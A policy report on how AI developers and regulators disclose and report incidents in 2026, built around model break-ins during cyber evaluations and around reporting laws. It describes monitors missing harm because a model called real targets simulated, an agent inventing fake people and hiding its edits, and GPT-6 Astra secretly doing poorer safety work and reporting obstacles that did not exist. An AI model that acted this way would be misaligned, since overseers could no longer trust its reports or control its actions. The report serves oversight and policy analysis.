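Much of the evidence about a model's aims comes from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model kept describing the targets as simulated in its reasoning. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But with the internal research model, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it in its reasoning. A developer should therefore check a model's actions both with and without its reasoning.

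Newer models may also have more control over their written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of tests with reasoning of a certain length, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Altering reasoning on instruction is different from altering it to deceive, but the better a model can follow such instructions, the less a developer can trust an innocent-looking log.

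Another weakness of rebuilding an incident as a simulation is that the model may recognize it as one. In Anthropic's reconstruction, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about a third. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the exercise can't establish what they would do if they mistook a real setting for a simulation.

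An outside investigator can at least correct for the developer's bias. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Outside review is especially useful here because Anthropic relied on Claude to check Claude's transcripts. After the fourth incident came to light, software scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other case as serious as the four. But a reviewer built on a similar model might accept the same excuses that misled the monitor.

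### Whom to tell at each grade of evidence

A developer rarely knows the model's motive when it has to decide whom to warn. Anthropic took about six weeks after its first announcement to reach a considered view, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The grades below therefore depend on what the model did and how often. They are suggestions drawn from the cases of 2026, not an industry standard.

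| Evidence | Example | Whom to tell | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| One odd output | A model reports a test that it never ran | The team using the model, which records it where safety staff can search | The same day |
| A repeated pattern | A model does worse work on one kind of task and hides it | Internal safety leadership, then deployers who rely on that work, then other developers | Days for leadership, a few weeks for the others |
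| A crossed limit with no known outside victim | A model gets out of its test environment but reaches only the developer's own systems | Safety leadership, whoever built the test, the maker of any faulty software, then other developers and government | Hours for leadership, days for the others |
| Harmful action against outsiders | A model enters a stranger's network | The affected organisations first, then government, other developers, exposed deployers and the public | Hours for victims, about a week for the public |

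A single odd output usually means nothing, and reporting each one to outsiders would make important warnings harder to notice. Recording each one is still useful, because the tenth similar output may reveal a pattern. For the same reason, one person should not be able to close a repeated flag alone. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

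When a pattern appears, the developer can limit the model before understanding the cause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access.

When an AI system crosses a limit, the result can look like an ordinary technical fault. According to OpenAI's timeline of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, heavy activity by AI agents knocked out an internal service on 4 July 2026. By 8 July the company had rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about a flaw. The agents regained internet access that same day and began attacking Hugging Face on 9 July, as Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI had told the right outsider about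 the software, but the outage was also evidence about the agents. The safest response would have been to keep them switched off until somebody understood what they had been doing.

Deployers need a warning if they run the same model under similar conditions. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely, so ordinary customers had little to do in response. Organisations that use Mythos 5 without those filters have much more reason to want the details of those incidents.

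### Who noticed the break-ins, and who learned when

The first public sign came on 16 July, when Hugging Face reported an AI-powered breach. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's team had separately noticed strange activity by its models. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

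That announcement led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it contacted the affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Irregular also tested models for Meta and Google, and says it told all the relevant developers in late July.

| Case | When the model acted | Who noticed | Whom they told | When the public learned |
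|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Security teams at both companies | Each other | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Three Claude incidents | From April | Anthropic, by 24 July | Irregular and the affected organisations, from 27 July | 30 July |
| A fourth Claude incident | January | Anthropic, in August | The affected parties | September |
| UK government test | 25–28 July | The testers, on 28 July | Cybersecurity authorities the same day, GitHub and others before publication | 4 August |
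| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not given in August | Not given in August | Not given in August | 5 August |
| Google's Gemini | May | Irregular, which told Google in late July | Three companies and federal authorities | 18 September |

Some of the Claude incidents went unnoticed for much longer than Anthropic took to publish them once it had found them. The earliest of the first three dated from April, and the fourth went unnoticed for about seven months. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the intrusions and might never have learned of them without Anthropic's search. Anthropic's July account lists the people it told, including the operators of the software repository, but mentions no government agency.

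Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error like the one in Anthropic's tests. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. On 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, 18 questions, including when Meta had detected the activity, when it had told the victim, and whether it had told any federal agency. A first announcement should include these basic facts of an escalation.

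Google waited about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. It informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but told the public only after The Wall Street Journal asked questions, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google argued that the event did not warrant disclosure because Gemini did no damage and stopped when it discovered the mistake. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to find weaknesses in its systems and pays them for it, but none of the three companies had invited Gemini.

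Google also said that the model had "acted appropriately". RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* reports that Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, criticised the company for disclosing late and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly. Anthropic's experience supports her second point, because its research model also stopped by itself and the reruns suggested that this was luck. Unless Google ran similar tests, three stops are weak evidence that Gemini would stop again.

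Irregular's defence of the timing is stronger. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, the company told CNBC that the Gemini case was the same issue others had already reported and not a materially separate incident. Other developers did know about the fault in the tests by August, but not how a third company's model had behaved when it encountered it. They would need that information to judge whether the problem lay only in the tests.

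### The British case

The strongest signs of deception came from tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that checks advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July, it ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. Unlike Irregular's tests, this one gave the models internet access on purpose. The testers had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, as they usually did in such tests.

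AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages that later agents found and used.

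The same model looks considerably worse in the British evidence than in Anthropic's own four incidents, where Anthropic found neither concealment nor cooperation between agents. The test was partly to blame, because a faulty prompt in a number of runs implied that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI still does not know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. All the deception served the task the testers had set, so it is poor evidence that the agent had a separate goal. The maintainer still needed to know that the friendly strangers were fake, whatever the motive.

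AISI told the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Before publishing on 4 August, it worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and alert the users it had contacted. A government body may find such openness easier than a company does because it has no product to protect, but AISI still had to admit that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

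### Two disclosures without an outside victim

OpenAI's researchers first noticed on 20 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The model added needless preconditions, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

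To test the suspicion, OpenAI prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. Excluding open refusals reduced the gap from six percentage points to five, and excluding every run in which the model had written even a brief ethical doubt reduced it to 0.75 points.

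This suggests that the model disapproved of some of the work and did less of it without saying so, but something else about those runs could have caused both the doubts and the poor results. Marcus Williams, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thinks the model found the tasks "sketchy" but did not want to refuse openly. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to hold back safety research. Its monitors had failed to flag the behaviour as misalignment, so people who knew what good work should look like had to raise the alarm.

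OpenAI published its findings on 4 November, 11 weeks after the first sign. The controlled tests were worth waiting for, but any outside safety researcher who used Astra in the meantime had no public warning. OpenAI could have sent those researchers a short notice in September, telling them to repeat important safety work with a second model. If the suspicion had turned out to be wrong, the researchers would have lost only a few days.

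The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the newspaper, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI acted before the public was exposed to the model but released only an outline of the evidence, whereas it published detailed evidence about the earlier Astra while that model was still its flagship.

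Withholding a model protects deployers better than any warning. But employees may still use it internally, and a competitor with similar training methods may be about to release a model with the same fault. "More deception" is too vague for that competitor to test for. A description of the failed tests would be much more useful, and OpenAI could share it through the Frontier Model Forum without publishing it.

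The next release also makes the missing details matter more. According to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Outsiders would need comparable results for the shelved model to judge how much OpenAI repaired.

### What safety frameworks promise

Most leading developers have published a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says it aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google decides whether a risk is material and whether its own safeguards have dealt with it. Even then, it does not promise to share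 information, and aims to do so only where this would help make AI safe.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 was firmer, committing the company to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than its basic safety standard. But both promises depend mainly on what a model can do, whereas the break-ins of 2026 concerned what models had done. Even a fairly weak model can enter a poorly protected network. Google told federal authorities about Gemini although the incident did not obviously meet the conditions in its framework. Laws in some places set their own triggers and deadlines for such reports.

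The December 2025 study that gave Amazon 75% for its wording on information sharing scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The method rewards clear, specific commitments, which is useful because nobody can hold a company to a vague one. It can't measure whether a company keeps its commitments, so neither a high nor a low score establishes whether a developer would search its transcripts or call a victim within the hour.

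After the break-ins, Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. It also asked outside testers to confirm before each exercise that the environment is sealed, to tell the model exactly what is out of bounds, and to watch the runs as they happen. OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face lists centralising its incident response among the company's next steps. These commitments fit the failures of 2026 better than the capability thresholds do. A good framework would also name the recipients and set a deadline in days.

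### The price of speaking early

Early accounts can be wrong. Anthropic's July account of the break-ins correctly reported the main facts about who had been affected but got the explanation wrong. A developer can avoid many such errors by publishing the facts first, without claiming to know the motive.

A false alarm also does less harm if it stays private. Suppose a warning makes a company spend $5,000 checking its systems and, if the intrusion is real, saves it $500,000. The warning is worth sending whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 1%. A public announcement needs better evidence, because it can frighten many people who have nothing to check. It also invites suspicion. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators questioned whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools.

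Legal exposure is a more serious deterrent. An admission that a model entered a stranger's network can help a plaintiff or a prosecutor, and even a partial account leads people to demand the rest. Fortune (2026) reports that three days after OpenAI's first announcement, other AI executives were pressing the company for details, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions while the investigation continued. The senator sent Meta 18 questions within two days of its confirmation. By staying silent, Google avoided public questions about Gemini for another six weeks. Regulators will teach the industry to delay disclosure if they treat a company that speaks first more harshly than one that waits for a journalist.

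Attackers could learn from a full account, but the developer can usually prevent this by first telling the victims and the makers of the faulty software, waiting for the repair, and publishing the method later or not at all. In July, Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript but held back the others to protect the organisations involved. Other developers need to know what conditions led to the behaviour more urgently than they need a working attack.

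Disclosure also puts developers at a competitive disadvantage, especially those that look hardest for problems in their own models. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained one version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises in respecting limits and another without them. It chose the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now thinks that was a mistake. A rival could use that admission to win customers. But every developer has to choose between a cautious model and a convenient one, so the admission may prevent more harm than anything else in the assessment.

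Developers could reduce this penalty by publishing how much they searched. A company that found four incidents among 481 million transcripts may look better than one that found none because it never searched. Developers could also agree to notify victims within hours, publish the basic facts within about a week, and publish the explanation when it is ready. Anthropic published six days after identifying its first three incidents and AISI seven days after detecting its own, so a week is realistic when the developer can still switch the model off.

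## Which incidents must be reported to regulators, and which escape the rules

California law already required AI developers to report critical safety incidents when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. State officials said the attack did not meet the law's threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and the attack hurt nobody.

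### Who must report, and how quickly

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The law requires incident reports from "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions but sets a much shorter reporting deadline.

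The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Reports on these models are due "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
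|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models have a link to New York | The same incidents | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | No, from 1 January 2027 |
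| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes, since 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Providers that signed it | Serious incidents involving their models | The same bodies | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, for signatories |
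| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, whom deployers must alert | Serious incidents | The authority in the country where the incident happened | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | No, postponed |

The postponement comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems will begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The amendment left the duty for general-purpose models in place, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it.

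SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

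A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

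The 24-hour rule applies only if a critical safety incident is creating the danger. A user who tells a chatbot about a planned shooting does not normally meet any of the four definitions of such an incident, so the rule does not normally require anyone to tell the police about that user.

The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't check its records may never have to report it. Anthropic didn't discover its January break-in until August, so if the law had covered it, the 15 days would have started seven months after the break-in. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such monitoring would help more than a shorter deadline, which does nothing about incidents that nobody has noticed.

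The penalties for failing to report are modest. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws fine only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but neither law fines them for failing to do so.

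### A model that deceives its developer

The deception rule is the only part of SB 53's definition that a developer can meet without anyone being harmed. It has four conditions:

1. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer.
2. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
4. The way it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

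Suppose a model working inside a company copies itself to an unmonitored server, deletes the log entries and tells an engineer that the logs are complete. The developer should report this even though nobody has been hurt. If the law required reports only after an injury, regulators would not have to be told about this incident, and a model that has escaped monitoring may give no further sign before it does harm.

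The exception for evaluations is sensible. Developers build tests that try to get models to deceive them. If every successful test led to a formal report, the companies that tested most would look the most dangerous and could improve their record by testing less.

The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If a model tampers with its monitor during an ordinary coding test, the developer can't rely on the exception. Developers might be tempted to describe such a test afterwards as a search for deception, so they should record each test's purpose before running it.

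The known cases of 2026 mostly fall outside the rule. Anthropic found no concealment in its four break-ins. In the British government's test, an agent invented people to fool a software maintainer, but SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. GPT-6 Astra comes closest to being covered, because during normal work it told OpenAI's researchers about obstacles that did not exist. But it is unclear whether doing poor work and hiding it subverts "controls or monitoring", and OpenAI found no strategy behind the behaviour.

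The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. The developer must decide whether a lie has materially raised the risk of a disaster with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, and nobody can reliably measure that. An honest company could reasonably decide either way about Astra.

Some of these cases may still reach the state through summaries that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries cover any assessment the developers make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A summary is less useful than a prompt report, but it could show a pattern that no single incident would.

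### Confidential reports and employees who speak up

California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests. This should make developers more candid, since a report may describe a security flaw that hasn't been fixed. California may share a report with its legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York may share reports with other government bodies.

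Neither law requires the state to warn other developers. In July 2026, several companies had used tests that came from the same supplier and had the same fault. If just one company had reported the fault to California, the others could have gone on running the tests.

No official totals of reports are available yet. California must publish anonymised figures from 1 January 2027, and New York from 2028. Because frontier developers are so few, even anonymised figures may be easy to trace to a company, and a state may have to leave out useful details. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, so if California's first count is close to zero, its definition of a reportable incident is probably too narrow.

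Employees can tell the state about a problem that their company has not reported. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for doing so or using contracts to prevent it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection covers disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to a journalist.

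A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the reporting employee monthly on its investigation. Its officers and directors see the reports at least every quarter, except any the employee has accused. If an employee sues over losing their job and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the loss, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

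These protections apply only to employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who find a problem have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. These protections would also have done little for the OpenAI employees who wanted to report Van Rootselaar. The threat from one suspected gunman does not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, OpenAI was not breaking the law by staying silent, and the Canadian police are not among the listed recipients of protected reports.

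New York's original frontier AI law protected employees, contractors and company officers who reported safety concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the March 2026 amendment removed these protections. The state's general labour law still protects workers who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but developers there don't have to provide the anonymous channel that California requires. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

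### Ten incidents put to the test

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether rules like these would catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on rules from public health, finance and other fields. They then applied it to ten incidents and compared it with SB 53 and the EU's rules as they stood in April 2026. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

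1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope, or do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, the case is escalated at once, even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, they are assessed together.
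5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it caused irreversible damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries may share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues classified five of the ten incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

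One of the escalated cases involved sexualised images that users of the chatbot Grok made of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour. A single image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, but the fourth criterion groups the images because they share a cause, and their total harm is far greater. Gomez and colleagues write that the images together reached level 4 or 5, which is enough to escalate. That rating depended partly on their own judgement since, by their account, the case did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's quantified descriptions.

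An exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, led to an alert. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software log in to other services. The actual harm was limited, but the case met the eighth criterion as a near miss because criminals could have done much more with the tokens.

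The Tumbler Ridge warning was one of the discarded cases. Gomez and colleagues reasoned that OpenAI's systems could have helped someone detect the attack but did not help cause it, so the case failed the first criterion and they did not assess it further.

That is defensible for a procedure about international responses, since Canada did not need other governments to help contain the shooting. But definitions of AI incidents concern harm that a model causes, so a company's failure to pass on a warning does not count, however serious the result. Regulators who receive only AI incident reports will not learn how many such warnings a company dismissed. SB 53 also leaves out these failures, and even the shooting involved fewer than the 50 victims that its definition of catastrophic risk requires.

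The order of the criteria also matters. The eighth might have covered the case, because other developers could easily make the same mistake with their own users, but the first excluded it before the eighth could apply. That exclusion may have been wrong, since Mother Jones' account of the chat logs describes ChatGPT giving Van Rootselaar advice about a home-made gun part.

Gomez and colleagues also discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. This fits badly with their rule that help with such weapons should be escalated before any harm occurs. Investigators will often not know in the first days what a chatbot told the suspect. It would be better to ask first whether AI may have been involved, and to let assessors revise the answer later.

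Ten cases, which Gomez and colleagues chose to cover different kinds of risk, can't show how often the procedure works. The people who designed the procedure also applied it, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The obvious next step is for several teams to score the same incidents separately and compare results. Those incidents should include many harmless ones, because a test made up almost entirely of serious cases provides little evidence about false alarms.

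### Why incidents escape the rules

Gomez and colleagues use this exercise to identify four causes of missed incidents. These findings depend less on the choice of cases, because anyone can check them against the laws.

#### Waiting for confirmed harm

A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. If the duty to report the theft begins only after someone is hurt, the developer may never learn that it applies. Gomez and colleagues want an immediate report when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

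SB 53 is even narrower on this point than they suggest. They quote a definition under which a theft also counts if it causes property damage, but that wording comes from the part of the law that protects employees. The reporting duty requires death or bodily injury, as a California State Assembly committee also explains in its analysis. If a thief used stolen weights to empty thousands of bank accounts, the theft would still not be reportable under that part of the definition.

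Gomez and colleagues describe SB 53's deception rule as the only trigger in current rules that does not require confirmed harm, but the EU's code of practice comes close to having another. Its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, even if no one is injured. The code would probably have required a signatory to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

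#### Judging incidents one at a time

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of "a single incident", so small harms from separate incidents are not added together, even if they share a cause. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has a better rule for banks and other financial firms. They must combine related computer failures that share a root cause before deciding whether the failures are serious enough to report.

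An AI law could likewise require reports of repeated failures by one model. An agent deleting one customer's files is a technical fault, but a regulator should know if the same agent deletes files at 400 companies in a month, even if no single company loses much.

Combining incidents across developers is harder because no developer sees the others' cases. Some patterns may not appear in any developer's records. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* gives the example of state-run influence campaigns that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected.

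#### Thresholds nobody can measure

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. To apply it, a developer would first have to list those laws and work out how a breach of each would appear in its own data, which would be hard for an engineer with a few days to file a report.

SB 53 has the opposite problem. Its threshold of 50 victims is clear, but so high that the law misses many serious cases. Gomez and colleagues describe a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall below both the casualty and the damage thresholds.

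DORA is again a useful middle course. Its thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and losses above €100,000. A firm can check all of these within days, and they cover incidents well short of a disaster.

#### Rules built for single events

Some harms are ongoing, with no clear beginning or end for a company to report. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Treating this as an incident would create a permanent duty to report, but if the law leaves it out, the regulator will not hear about it even when it gets worse.

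Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed level. Suppose the normal rate among ChatGPT users is 0.07%, and a regulator sets the limit at 0.09%. If a new version of the model pushed the rate to 0.10%, an increase of more than 200,000 people a week, OpenAI would have to report the change. The regulator could then ask what had changed in the model.

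This is a good idea, but a higher rate doesn't prove that the model is causing harm. The rate may rise because the company has improved its detection or because more people in distress are using the chatbot. Companies also measure different things. OpenAI counts signs of a mental-health emergency, while Anthropic has studied conversations that might weaken a person's ability to think and act independently. Until companies agree on definitions, each will in effect set its own limit.

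### Would broader rules bury the important reports?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad definitions would produce so many reports that regulators would struggle to find the important ones. It also expects vague definitions to make companies report inconsistently, so nobody could compare their figures.

In the British government's security exercise, models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, a developer that ran 100,000 similar tests a year and had to report every such run would file about 8,000 reports, most of them about minor misbehaviour in a sealed environment.

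Regulators can ask for early reports without asking for many of them. International public health rules already work this way. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, countries must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. The list is short, so it does not overwhelm anyone, and other countries are warned while there is still time to act.

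An equivalent list for AI might include the confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights and any case where a model enters an outsider's systems without permission. Such a list would have covered the break-ins of 2026 but not the thousands of minor failures inside sealed tests.

A list of reportable AI incidents can't work exactly like a list of reportable diseases, because a laboratory can confirm smallpox but no test can establish that a model meant to deceive its developer. The AI list should therefore describe events that investigators can verify, such as a break-in, rather than motives.

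Leaving near misses to voluntary sharing, as the Forum prefers, has another weakness. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger early, and that they have the least reason to report it. The Forum's members may tell each other about a flaw, but regulators cannot learn from voluntary reports what a company chooses not to disclose.

Existing rules largely address the Forum's concern that deadlines will expire before anyone has found the cause. California and New York ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, and developers can amend the report later. Under the EU code, developers submit a first report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

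### What the next laws would change

Illinois's SB 315, which also requires independent audits, will impose similar rules from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An auditor who reads a company's internal records could find incidents the company failed to report. New York dropped its audit requirement when it amended the RAISE Act, but it is preparing to enforce the rest. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a portal for developers and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

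California may soon widen its own rules. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations, not yet law, that include more incident reporting and independent safety testing throughout a model's development. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, and it can't do that if its definition of an incident excludes most of what goes wrong.

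Members of Congress have made three major proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would give the regulator a chance to ask about earlier incidents.

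The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see near misses themselves. The regulator would then depend less on a company's willingness to report. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, which would give companies a reason to prevent such harm but also to write down less about it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to begin.

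None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to meet the state deadlines. But California and New York already allow a developer to follow a federal reporting rule instead, if the state finds it at least as strict as its own. A single federal report could satisfy both states, although the developer would still have to send New York a copy. If Congress copied California's definition, however, developers would not have to report an attack like the Hugging Face one to the federal government either.

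## How governments and developers would respond together to a loss of control

In the break-ins of 2026, the people running the models could switch them off once they understood what was happening. They could not switch off a model running on machines outside their control because someone had stolen it or it had copied itself. Nobody has confirmed such a case, so the evidence on how to respond comes mainly from plans and rehearsals.

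### Detection, escalation and containment

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, divides the work into three steps. It defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

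| Step | Gap in July 2025 | Work for developers | Work for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | No agreement on the best warning signs, and little independent checking of developers' tests | Create standard, reliable tests | Agree on a definition and criteria with developers, track computing resources |
| Escalation | No clear threshold for starting an emergency response | Write escalation protocols and rehearse them | Consider compulsory reporting, protect whistleblowers, coordinate with other countries |
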